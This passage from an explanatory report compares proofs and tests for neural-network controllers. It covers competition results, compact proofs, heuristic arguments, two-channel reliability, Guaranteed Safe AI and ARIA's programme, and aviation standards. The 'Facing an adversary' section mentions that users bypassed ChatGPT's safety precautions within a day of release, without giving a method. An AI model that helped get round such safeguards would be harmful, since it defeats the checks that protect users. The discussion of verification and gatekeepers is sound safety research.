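The tolerance added 382 incorrect answers to SobolBox's record, all on safeNLP, a set of 1,080 problems about classifying sentences. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled all of them, with 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples. Yet the strict check accepted 795 "holds" answers from SobolBox, so at least 362 properties counted as both true and false. With the tolerance, nearly half of those 795 answers turned out to be wrong.

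SobolBox did far better on networks with few inputs. On the four benchmarks whose networks have two to five inputs, including ACAS Xu, the organisers accepted 201 of its "holds" answers and penalised it once. The safeNLP networks have 30 inputs, and a box in 30 dimensions has over a billion corners, so sampling can easily miss a violation. Most controllers in the closed-loop competition have few inputs, so sampling may work well on them, but these results don't cover closed loops.

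The extra errors lowered SobolBox's score by only 64 points. On safeNLP its raw points fell from 6,950 to −54,170, but a tool's score on a benchmark cannot fall below zero, so further wrong answers have no effect on the score once it reaches zero.

All 19 of NNV's penalties came from a single image-classification benchmark. The results list only one total for NNV, so they do not show how its conformal method performed. If that method produced the 19 answers, its statistical claims might still be true, because a conformal result limits how often a randomly chosen input breaks the property, and a single counterexample is little evidence against such a limit. The penalties would still be fair, because under the competition's rules one counterexample is enough to show that a property does not hold, and the tool had reported "rarely fails" as "holds".

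In 2026, SobolBox returned far fewer "holds" answers. The organisers accepted 204 of them and recorded only two incorrect results of any kind. For some benchmarks, SobolBox now has a search mode that never returns "holds". But the benchmarks had also changed, and the organisers no longer penalised a "holds" when the counterexample worked only within the tolerance, so changes to the tool may not explain all of the improvement. NNV and its successor n2v, which also has a conformal method, had no incorrect results.

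Researchers who analyse ordinary programs dealt with a similar problem earlier. *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015), a manifesto by Livshits, Sridharan, Smaragdakis and colleagues, observes that practical tools for analysing whole programs deliberately ignore some features of the programming language, such as JavaScript's "eval", which runs text as code. A tool that allowed for everything the text might do would produce results too imprecise to use. The manifesto calls an analysis "soundy" if it is sound apart from specific, known exceptions, and it asks researchers to state those exceptions and explain their consequences.

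A reachability proof that ignores rounding would be soundy in this sense, because readers know exactly what it leaves out. SobolBox's "holds" answers are not soundy, even though its developer is equally open about the tool, because a missed violation could be anywhere in the input range. A disclosure for a sampling method has to describe how the method chose its samples and how well it finds known failures.

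### Compact proofs

Another approach uses knowledge of how a network works to make a proof shorter. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out, from a trained network's weights, what procedure the network carries out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied it to 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They found that these networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller whole number, and then copy the numbers that receive the most attention.

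They used this understanding to prove lower bounds on accuracy, which here means the share of all 16.8 million possible inputs that a network gets right.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the network's overall structure | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use how it treats large and small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
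| Same, without a technique for combining bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. Attention forms a weighted average, so if the network is right on the relevant simple inputs, it is also right on mixtures of them. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and loses less than five percentage points. The third proof is another 16 times shorter but loses another 25 points, because it groups the smaller numbers together and assumes the worst case for each group.

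The last two rows show the problem with taking the worst case of two parts of the network separately. This ignores the inputs they share, just as interval arithmetic let both neurons in the toy network equal 1. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average of one part into the other before bounding them, which doubles the proved accuracy at the same proof length.

Compact proofs are less informative than trying every input, but they are just as rigorous. They assume that any part of the network the researchers do not understand lowers accuracy as much as possible, so limited understanding weakens the bound without creating a gap in the proof. The proved property is still an average, so a network with a proved accuracy of 95.31% could be wrong on nearly 790,000 inputs, and the bound does not identify them.

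*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for grading explanations of networks, since a more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound. Gross and colleagues found some support for this. When proofs simplified the attention calculation to a single pattern, the bounds were tighter for networks that fitted the pattern better, although in the clearest case the fit explained only 41% of the variation.

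The main obstacle is that small errors compound. Gross and colleagues simplified each of several matrices separately and assumed the worst combination of the leftover errors. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound worthless. Their network had only one layer and performed a toy task. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens.

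### Heuristic arguments

Suppose a calculation contains 100 small errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. In the worst case they add up to 1. If both signs are equally likely and the errors are independent, the total reaches 0.5 or −0.5 only about once in 1.8 million cases. The second figure is far more useful, but nobody has proved that the errors are independent.

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) study this kind of reasoning, which treats quantities as independent until someone gives a reason not to. The conclusion is provisional, so if an engineer discovers that all 100 errors come from the same rounding rule and share a sign, the estimate has to change.

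Mathematicians have long reasoned this way. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), which builds on this work, cites a heuristic argument for Fermat's last theorem that Erdős and Ulam published in 1971, more than 20 years before anyone proved it. The theorem states that no two positive nth powers add up to another nth power when n is greater than 2. High powers are rare, with only 10 sixth powers up to a million compared with 1,000 squares. If sums of two sixth powers behave like random numbers, they will hardly ever be sixth powers themselves.

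A heuristic argument works from the structure of a problem and, unlike sampling, needs no test runs. It could therefore estimate failure rates that are too low to measure by testing. Confirming by testing that a failure rate is at most one in 1.8 million, with 99.9999% confidence, would take about 25 million failure-free runs.

Presuming independence can also go badly wrong. About 7% of whole numbers near a million are prime, so if primality were independent, two consecutive numbers would both be prime about 0.5% of the time. In fact this never happens, because one of the two is always even. Here one more observation corrects the estimate, but in a large network people may miss the observation that matters.

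Christiano and colleagues want a formal procedure, called a heuristic estimator, that estimates a quantity from a set of arguments about it. They list conditions it should meet and show that one simple version is inadequate. Their main open problem is whether any estimator can accept the intuitively valid arguments without also accepting spurious ones. Until engineers have such an estimator, someone who wants a controller to look safe can present only the arguments that lower the estimated failure rate.

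## Which is more useful, a gap-free proof or a more informative argument with gaps?

Some proofs can be ranked by logic alone. If two proofs reach the same conclusion, the one with weaker assumptions is better for any purpose, because it applies in every situation where the other does and in some where the other doesn't. For example, VenMAS's proof for VerticalCAS at −19.5 feet per second covers every acceleration the benchmark allows the pilot, so it is better than a proof that assumes the pilot always picks the middle one. Similarly, if two proofs have the same assumptions, the one with the stronger conclusion is better. A proof that a car keeps its distance for 10 seconds is better than a proof that covers only the first 5.

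A weaker assumption is always at least as likely to be true as a stronger one, but the converse does not hold. For example, "the road is dry" may be more likely than "the lidar loses no rays", but either can be true without the other, so neither is weaker. Ranking them by likelihood requires judging the place where the car will drive, and two competent engineers may disagree.

Arguments with gaps fit into the same ordering, because engineers can turn any gap into an assumption that the missing step is correct. If two arguments state the same assumptions and reach the same conclusion, the gap-free one is better because the other needs an extra assumption. But anyone can make an argument gap-free by assuming whatever is missing, so the absence of gaps is worth little unless all the assumptions are believable.

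In practice, the two kinds of argument usually differ in both their assumptions and their conclusions. A proof shows that a controller never fails, given a model of the plant and its surroundings. A series of tests supports only the conclusion that the controller rarely fails. It requires no model of the plant, but it does assume that future conditions will resemble those of the tests. Which result is more useful depends on the decision to be made.

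### A worked comparison

For example, a team might have two results for the same controller. The first is a sound, gap-free proof that the controller never fails under certain assumptions about the car, its sensors and the traffic. The team thinks there is a 0.9 probability that all these assumptions will hold in operation. The second is a set of 13,809 test runs without a failure, which gives 99.9999% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The calculations below treat that limit as certain because the other doubts are far larger.

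A probability of 0.9 is not especially pessimistic. If a proof needs five assumptions and each has a 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 10%. Teams mostly estimate these probabilities by judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, propose a systematic method based on how a safety argument divides its main claim into smaller ones.

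The proof leaves a probability of at most 0.1 that the controller is unsafe. It does not show how often an unsafe controller would fail. When the lidar assumption was false for the racing car, some verified networks crashed in most of their runs and others in only a few. An unsafe controller could fail in every run, so the proof alone allows up to 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 expected failures in a million runs.

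The test allows up to 1,000 expected failures in a million runs, a hundredth of what the proof allows. But if the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, at least one failure in a million runs would be practically certain. The test therefore can't support a claim that the car will complete all million runs safely, while the proof supports that claim with probability 0.9.

The test also has its own assumption, that future runs come from the same distribution as the test runs. Suppose the team gives this a probability of 0.95. If it is false, the controller might again fail every time, so the limit on expected failures becomes

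0.95 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 50,950

Almost all of this comes from doubt about the distribution. Showing that the failure rate is at most one in a million would take about a thousand times as many test runs, but would lower the total only to about 50,001.

More generally, let q be the probability that the proof's assumptions hold and r the probability that the test's assumption holds. The worst-case failure rates are then 1 − q for the proof and 1 − 0.999r for the test. The proof gives the lower worst-case rate whenever q is greater than 0.999r, so the comparison depends almost entirely on which assumptions are more likely to hold. For a controller that relies on a camera, this will often be the test's assumption, because the proof needs an equation for the camera's images and nobody has an accurate one.

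### Choosing between designs

Two controllers with the same proof under the same assumptions may behave very differently when an assumption fails, as the racing car's networks did. Ten runs of each controller in a hallway with exposed reflective surfaces would reveal most of this difference, which the proof cannot show.

If both designs pass every test, engineers can compare them by widening the disturbance limits in the model until one proof fails, then preferring the design whose proof still holds. Lin and colleagues distinguished between steering rules for a taxiing aircraft this way. The comparison detects differences that would otherwise take an enormous number of test runs to find. It is less reliable when the failed proof attempt returns "unknown", because a loose approximation in the tool may have caused the failure.

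### Approving a fleet

A regulator who approves a fleet needs to know how many accidents to expect. If each failure is a collision and the fleet makes a million trips a day, a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 trips allows up to a thousand collisions a day. The test result is far too weak for this decision, and a strong enough test would take too long.

The proof's conclusion is strong enough, but if one of its assumptions is false, it is probably false for the whole fleet. The regulator would therefore face a 90% chance of no failures and up to a 10% chance that every car has the same fault. Many regulators would reject that risk even if the average number of accidents were acceptable.

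A limited release reduces this risk, and the proof makes a failure during that release easier to act on, an advantage not reflected in the worst-case numbers. The proof implies that no failures will occur under its stated conditions, so a single one would prove that an assumption is false or that the proof contains an error, and the regulator could halt the release. One failure in the first thousand trips would be consistent with the test result, so it would give the regulator no clear reason to stop.

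### Facing an adversary

Because an attacker can find one failing case and repeat it, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in ordinary traffic puts no limit on how often the controller fails under attack. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about testing AI systems in general, warning that an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. It notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users bypassed its safety precautions within a day of its release.

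A proof covers rare cases as fully as common ones, so an attacker has to make one of its assumptions false, for instance by shining a laser into the lidar. The probability of 0.9 was a judgement about ordinary operation, so it doesn't apply under attack. But unlike a record of successful tests, a proof gives the defenders a list of conditions to protect, and they can add a second sensor or a monitor for each one.

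### Arguments for and against gap-free proofs

Besides covering every case, a proof can be easier for outsiders to check. A regulator who distrusts the developer can run a small proof checker, whereas relying on a test record means trusting the people who produced it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, which countries could ratify partly because each could verify what the others were doing. The comparison holds for the steps of the proof, but checking its assumptions still requires access to the real car and its surroundings.

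Dalrymple and colleagues argue that stating the assumptions also lets regulators and the public reject a premise they find unacceptable. They report that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. That history is good evidence for quantitative models, but it does not favour gap-free proofs in particular, because bridge engineers work with measured strengths, estimated loads and generous safety margins.

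The most common objection to proofs is that they create false confidence. Readers remember "proved" and forget the conditions, as the advertisements for VIPER encouraged them to do. Tests can mislead in the same way, as the second highway network's crash-free runs did, but a proof's conclusion is more absolute, so a reader who overlooks one of its conditions makes a bigger mistake.

A more serious objection is that researchers tend to work on what they can prove. They have spent years running verifiers on ten ACAS Xu properties, none of which requires the aircraft to stay apart. In the worked comparison, a faster or more precise verifier would not lower the limit of 100,000 expected failures. Raising the probability that the assumptions hold from 0.9 to 0.99 would lower it to 10,000, and that requires measuring sensors and surveying the places where the car will drive. The best reply is that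 engineers often don't know which assumptions to investigate until they attempt a proof. The attempt can also expose faults, as when Prebet and colleagues discovered that "brake" in the highway simulator could make a car speed up.

Researchers may also alter a system to make it easier to verify, as when they shrank the taxiing aircraft's camera images to make the analysis feasible. The simplified controller may perform worse than the original, and the proof does not apply to the original. A team can instead leave the network unverified and verify a simple monitor that overrides its unsafe actions. It can also model the surroundings with a wide range of possible behaviour rather than a simplified one, though the proof may then fail.

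These objections matter least for assumptions that engineers can enforce, such as the interval between commands or the maximum steering angle. Tests can rarely improve on a proof that rests on such assumptions. When the main assumption is about what a camera will record outdoors, a modest set of tests in realistic conditions will usually be more informative than a proof.

### Combining a proof with tests

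Most teams can have both kinds of evidence. The table continues the worked comparison, with a 0.9 probability that the proof's assumptions hold and a 0.95 probability that the test's assumption holds. If the proof's assumptions hold, there are no failures. If they are false but the test's assumption holds, the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The failure rate has no limit only if both are false.

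| Evidence | Limit on expected failures in a million runs |
|---|---|
| Proof alone | 100,000 |
| Test alone | 50,950 |
| Both, if the two doubts are independent | 5,095 |
| Both, if the proof's assumptions are false whenever the test's is | 50,050 |

If the doubts about the proof and the test are independent, combining the two gives a limit about ten times as good as the test alone. But if the team never considered wet roads, neither the plant equations nor the test runs include them. Rain then breaks the assumptions behind both the proof and the test, and adding the proof improves the limit by less than 2%.

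The team can also use the calculation to decide where to test. If the proof is sound, more runs under its assumptions mostly check the verifier and the program. Runs in which the team deliberately breaks an assumption show how badly the controller fails when the proof does not apply. If the team established a failure rate of at most 10% in those conditions, the proof's limit would fall from 100,000 to 10,000.

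In engineering, a multi-legged argument reaches one claim by several routes. A British defence standard suggested one leg based on logical proof and another based on statistical testing. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a probability model of such an argument for a protection system that must act on demand. The claim is that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands.

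In the model, the testing leg can be wrong because of a faulty oracle (the method testers use to decide whether each response was correct), and the proof leg can be wrong because of a faulty specification. Littlewood and Wright assume the worst in both cases, so a faulty oracle never reports a failure and every system passes verification against a faulty specification. They then calculate the doubt that remains after 4,602 successful tests and a successful proof.

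In Littlewood and Wright's example, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and the two together leave 0.045. This is a real gain, but a smaller one than if the two doubts were independent, which would give 0.014. The example is also more optimistic than it looks. Littlewood and Wright describe errors in the specification and the oracle as positively associated, but their probabilities imply a negative association. The specification is wrong with probability 0.35 and the oracle with probability 0.5, so independent errors would coincide with probability 0.175, yet the example uses 0.1. If that probability is raised to 0.25, which makes the association positive, their formula gives a combined doubt of 0.091, and the second leg removes only about a quarter of the doubt that the proof leaves.

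Another of their examples shows how much this one input can change the result. The specification is wrong with probability 0.2, and the verification process makes no mistakes. If the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, the combined doubt is 0.00022. If the oracle is always wrong in that case, the doubt is 0.098, over 400 times as high. The second figure is probably closer to ordinary practice, because testers often work out the expected results from the specification. For a learned controller, the equivalent mistake is to test it in a simulator that uses the same plant equations as the proof, since such a test can reveal a bug in the verifier but not an error in the equations.

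Littlewood and Wright also found cases where a successful proof lowers confidence in the claim. In one, 10,006 successful tests give a confidence of 0.9996, and adding a successful proof reduces it to 0.967. The assessor in this example thinks a system has only about a 1% chance of being perfect, so a successful proof would be unlikely if the specification were correct, whereas under the model's assumptions it is certain if the specification is faulty. The proof therefore raises the probability of a faulty specification from about 0.04% to 3.7%.

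Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold some of the beliefs in this example, but the reasoning is sensible. If a verifier quickly proves a property that everyone expected to fail, the team should suspect the property, which may be vacuous.

### The "possibly perfect" channel

The idea of combining evidence also applies to system design. A nuclear reactor may have two protection channels, either of which can shut it down. Experiments have shown that if each channel fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, it is unsafe to conclude that both fail together on only 1 in a million, because some demands are difficult for both.

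Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show that multiplication is valid for a different pair of probabilities. Let f be the probability that a complex channel fails on a random demand, and let g be the probability that a very simple channel is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. Whether the simple channel is perfect is a single fact about its design, so for known values of f and g it gives no information about whether the complex channel will fail on today's demand. Therefore

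P(system fails) ≤ f × g

With f = 1/1,000 and g = 1/100, the limit is 1 in 100,000. A proof about the simple channel helps even if it leaves some doubt, because it lowers g.

In practice nobody knows f and g exactly, and a misunderstanding about the requirements could raise both. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability c for causes common to both channels, and conservatively assume that the system always fails if such a cause exists. The limit becomes

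c + (1 − c) × f × g

They suggest c = 1/100,000, which gives a total of about 2 in 100,000 for the same f and g. If engineers improve both f and g to 1 in 10,000, their product falls to 1 in 100 million, but the total remains just above 1 in 100,000. After that, better testing and better proofs barely lower the total unless they also reduce the shared causes.

In *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo treat the same uncertainty differently, without requiring the doubts to be independent. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the result as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that f is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that g is too, they can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million demands.

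Littlewood and Rushby illustrate shared causes of failure with an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005 although it had plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft used whichever seemed healthier. The computer in use calculated the right commands but could not send them to the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both computers had failed. The main system and its backup both failed because they relied on the same mistaken idea of a "healthy" computer. A proof that each component met its own requirements would not have revealed this, so Littlewood and Rushby recommend verifying a monitor against the safety requirements of the whole system.

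A learned controller can serve as the complex channel, with a simple braking program as the possibly perfect one. Prebet and colleagues' highway monitor has roughly this structure. The formula is useful only if the two channels share few causes of failure. If both relied on the racing car's lidar, for example, c would be close to 1 in a hallway full of reflective walls. Extra channels can also act when they should not. Littlewood and Rushby calculate that risk separately. It matters for a car because needless hard braking on a highway can cause a crash.

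### Guaranteed Safe AI

A similar disagreement has developed over AI systems far more capable than a cruise controller. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone will never justify enough confidence in such systems. They propose Guaranteed Safe AI, which has three components. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, much as plant equations do for a controller. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.

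Each component has a scale of levels. World models range from none, through learned simulators and models that experts have audited, to specifications that hold in every possible world and so need no model. Verifiers range from informal tests to proofs that a person can read. Instead of a gap-free proof of safety, the approach also accepts a proved limit on the probability of harm or, in some cases, an estimate that becomes accurate as computing time increases. The scales rank methods by how much safety they would provide if they worked, so a high level is not evidence that a method will work.

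The central difficulty is the world model. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that formal verification only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used library for randomised software testing, would prefer researchers to list the threats directly and examine why each would or would not cause harm.

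Dalrymple and colleagues suggest two different guarantees for DNA synthesis. One is that a synthesiser cannot produce certain known pathogens. The other is that the risk of harmful applications from any given sequence stays below a set limit. The first is mostly a claim about software that compares sequences with a list, so a proof looks feasible, but it would not establish the second guarantee, because a harmful sequence missing from the list would pass. The second is what people want, but it depends on how unfamiliar molecules behave in human bodies. Hatfield-Dodds says that a similar proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro would require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Such criticism of the second guarantee does not refute the first.

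Dalrymple and colleagues offer several replies to the charge that the world is too complex to model. The most practical is to include uncertainty in the guarantee. Suppose a proof covers n steps and the world model has a probability of at most e of being wrong at each step, given that it has been right so far. The real system is then safe for all n steps with probability at least

(1 − e)ⁿ

If a controller acts every 0.1 seconds and e is one in a million, the formula gives 99.995% for 5 seconds, 96.5% for an hour and about 42% for a day. It counts every model error as a failure, so the true figures may be much better. But a guarantee over a long period with this formula requires a very accurate world model, and nobody has a reliable way to establish such a small e for an open environment.

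They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably, accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing because a safety proof needs a model that covers every course of events that matters, and a dangerous plan needs correct predictions about only one. The system's own predictions might also come from a network that no one can interpret or audit.

The most general reply from proponents of formal proof is that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is true, but strategies differ in which assumptions they need. A test on a real car needs no equation for reflections from a wall, because the real wall produces them. Without an accurate world model, engineers cannot prove that the car never fails, but they can still measure how often it does.

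Hatfield-Dodds also argues that AI models with billions of parameters are far too large to verify, and that proofs which treat floating-point numbers as real numbers are irrelevant. The first claim is right for current tools, but Dalrymple and colleagues' approach can also check each output of an AI system before anyone acts on it, which does not require analyzing the network. The second claim is too strong for small controllers with comfortable margins, where rounding hardly matters.

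Another defence of the approach is that engineers can design software, cryptography and hardware to make proofs easy, just as programmers can avoid constructs that a verifier cannot handle. This answers the objection that verifying arbitrary programs is impossible in general, because engineers do not have to verify whatever systems already exist. The defence works well for things people design from the start, but poorly for human bodies, weather and other drivers.

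The disagreement is narrower than the title of Hatfield-Dodds's talk suggests. Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to remain part of a portfolio and mainly objects to exaggerated claims. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a portfolio that includes tests, along with runtime monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong. They disagree about how much of the effort should go into world models for open environments, and there is little evidence yet that such models can support strong guarantees.

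### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple founded at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, published in early 2024, was to use frontier AI in safety-critical physical systems under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

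The programme has since changed course. Dalrymple, now its technical adviser, explained in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so a dedicated team to develop the necessary AI capabilities no longer seemed worth funding. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million set aside for that work was moved to tools for modelling and proof. According to the plan, timely international agreement on gatekeepers is also less likely than before.

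The first applications have changed too. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. These projects will test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in use, including code on millions of Android devices. Existing projects on physical and operational systems, such as pharmaceutical supply chains, will continue to their planned end.

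This shift moves the programme towards systems that people can model almost correctly, since a program's text determines most of what it does. Ammann also cites a precedent, an earlier American programme in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a piloted helicopter. The main obstacle then was the labour of writing proofs, which AI may greatly reduce.

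ARIA attributes the change mainly to the speed of AI progress and the growing threat of AI-assisted cyberattacks, though critics of Guaranteed Safe AI could read it as a concession that guarantees about the physical world are out of reach for now. The plan still lists energy grids, medical devices and robots as later targets. But Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must examine carefully. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, so it has limited time to show that its tools help people examine these for physical systems.

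## How should a verification result be reported?

People can examine a proof's assumptions only if its authors state them. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li and colleagues give the formula for applying a model-level guarantee to a real system, and they also survey what researchers state in practice.

### What researchers state today

Li and colleagues collected 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems, published between 2014 and 2024. Of these, 43 were about verification, 36 about control, and 25 about runtime assurance, which includes monitors and fallbacks. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They looked for words and phrases such as "assume", "given" and "provided that", and also recorded assumptions that a paper relied on implicitly.

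They then labelled each assumption by subject, using 14 tags in four categories. One assumption can have several tags. A deadline for a camera system, for example, concerns both timing and perception. The percentages below are shares of all 637 tags.

| Category | Share of tags | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | how the equations simplify the system, how well they fit it, properties of neural networks |
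| External constraints | 19.0% | other vehicles, people, faults, simulators |
| Physical | 18.7% | initial states, timing, limits of motors and brakes |
| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | sensors and perception |

Assumptions specific to neural networks are rare. Two modelling tags unrelated to networks account for 49.8% of all tags, while the two network-specific tags account for about 4%. Most papers treat a network as an ordinary function and state nothing about its properties.

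Li and colleagues conclude that researchers underspecify sensing and perception. The 8.5% share alone does not show this, because a proof might need ten modelling assumptions and only one about sensors. A better measure would be how many papers depend on a sensor but state no condition on it, but the survey does not report this number. Its comparison of safety and performance guarantees gives the conclusion more support. Perception makes up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than behind performance guarantees, even though perception errors can cause accidents.

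The labels also involved judgement. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their broadest tag, "system abstraction", may have absorbed some assumptions about sensors and networks. A second person coded only 10 to 20% of the sample, and they report no rate of agreement. They selected papers with explicit guarantees, which probably favoured work on modelling and verification. The results describe published papers, so engineers on deployed projects may state more or fewer assumptions.

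### Four recommendations and a template

The survey team recommends that authors say whether each guarantee depends on the initial set. If it does, they should give the set's shape and size and briefly show how the result changes as the set grows. They should also state numerical conditions for sensors, such as limits on noise, missing readings and delay, and test how the result changes with those limits. For neural networks, they should report basic properties such as a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change with the input.

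The fourth recommendation concerns randomness. Many papers replace it with a fixed limit, which hides how likely the system is to exceed that limit. Li and colleagues propose that authors state two probabilities:

Pr_D[ Pr_Ω[guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is taken over Ω, the distribution of runs the system will encounter in operation, and α is the largest acceptable failure rate. The outer probability is taken over D, the process by which engineers collected their test runs or measurements. An unlucky sample can make a poor controller look good, and δ limits how often this happens.

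For example, the test of 13,809 failure-free runs has α = 0.001 and δ = 0.000001. With the same α, the conformal limit based on 999 runs has a δ of about 0.37.

Neither α nor δ includes the chance that Ω is the wrong distribution, so authors have to describe Ω in terms a reader can compare with the place of use, such as "hallways with the reflective surfaces covered". A proof that covers every case has α = 0 and needs no δ, unless its authors estimated some of its limits from data.

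### What standards ask for

In aviation, DO-333 already requires developers to describe and justify every assumption behind their formal methods. Published in 2011, it is the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. It accepts only sound methods of analysis and still requires some tests on the real computer.

DO-178C expects engineers to trace each part of a program back to a requirement. In their slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE explain that nobody can do this directly for a trained network. To fill the gap, the two organisations are writing a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The slides give June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page later listed the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

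The first edition will cover only networks that are trained by supervised learning (from examples with known answers) and do not change in use. It will also exclude the two highest of aviation's five assurance levels, which apply to components whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Among the ARCH-COMP networks, the pendulum controllers would meet the training condition because they imitate examples, but the spacecraft docking controller would not because it was trained by reinforcement learning. The committee has left reinforcement learning to a second edition and plans a June 2027 study of the first edition's gaps.

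The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules as well as guidance. In response to the EU's AI Act, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA had not yet answered the comments when the article appeared. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

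These rules also leave reinforcement learning for later, as Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* explains. EASA based them on the second issue of its Concept Paper, a guidance document. EASA (2026) has since proposed a third issue that adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no person present. Comments closed in August.

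EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a study with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, found that formal methods can help show that a network is stable and robust and behaves as intended. It deliberately recommends no particular method or tool. Developers therefore know which objectives a proof might serve, but not what evidence an inspector will accept.

Outside aviation, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI safety in road vehicles. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues report that the ISO guidance recommends formal methods for high-risk systems and divides specification writing into three steps. A safety engineer identifies the hazard, a control engineer turns it into a requirement on the system, and a formal methods expert writes the requirement as a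 formula.

Fink and colleagues add that these specialists use different terms and often misunderstand each other. If a report gives all three versions of the property, a reader can check each translation. For the cruise controller, the hazard is a collision, the requirement is a safe following distance, and the formula is the benchmark's distance rule.

### Claims that software can read

A precise file format would prevent some misunderstandings. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a new version of the language researchers use to state properties of neural networks for verifiers. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) set out the theory behind it.

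A VNN-LIB file lists the conditions that a counterexample must satisfy. To prove that a controller's command never exceeds 2, an engineer writes the permitted range of each input and then asserts that the output is greater than 2. If the verifier shows that no input satisfies all these conditions, the property holds.

Version 2.0 requires the file to state the number format of each input and output, such as 32-bit floating point. An engineer can instead write "real", which allows the verifier to treat the network as an exact mathematical function. Roy and colleagues accept that such a result may be false for the program that runs, but they permit it if the person requesting the verification explicitly authorises it.

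The property file describes only the network's inputs and outputs, and the engineer gives the verifier the network in a separate file, usually in ONNX format. This lets people reuse a property when they export the network again, but the property file and the word "holds" do not make a complete claim because they don't identify the network. Authors have to add a fingerprint of the network file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Roy and colleagues also want them to record the versions of both formats, which people sometimes omit. ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute, so the version helps specify their meaning.

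VNN-LIB has no notation for a plant or for time. A user could still encode a simplified cruise control problem by declaring 50 copies of the network, one per control period, and linking them with arithmetic. But the language has only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so it cannot express the sine in the pendulum's equations or motion between two controller updates.

Sasaki and colleagues report that ARCH-COMP still distributes its closed-loop specifications as plain text and its plant equations as MATLAB functions or similar code. They call for a standard format like VNN-LIB, or a single file that also contains the control period and the connection between controller and plant. They mainly want to automate the competition and make it easier to enter.

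Such a file would also make results easier to interpret. For the attitude control benchmark, it would have had to specify whether "success" meant reaching the unsafe set or avoiding it, because a program could not have run the benchmark otherwise. But software can check only that a claim is complete and consistent. People would still have to test a physical lidar to find out whether it returns the distance to the nearest wall.

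### Twelve items to report

Together, the recommendations above do not provide a complete format for reporting closed-loop results. Li and colleagues, for example, do not ask for the number format or an independent check of the proof. The list below, which nobody has tested as a whole, combines their advice, the standards, and the unstated details on which published results have turned out to depend.

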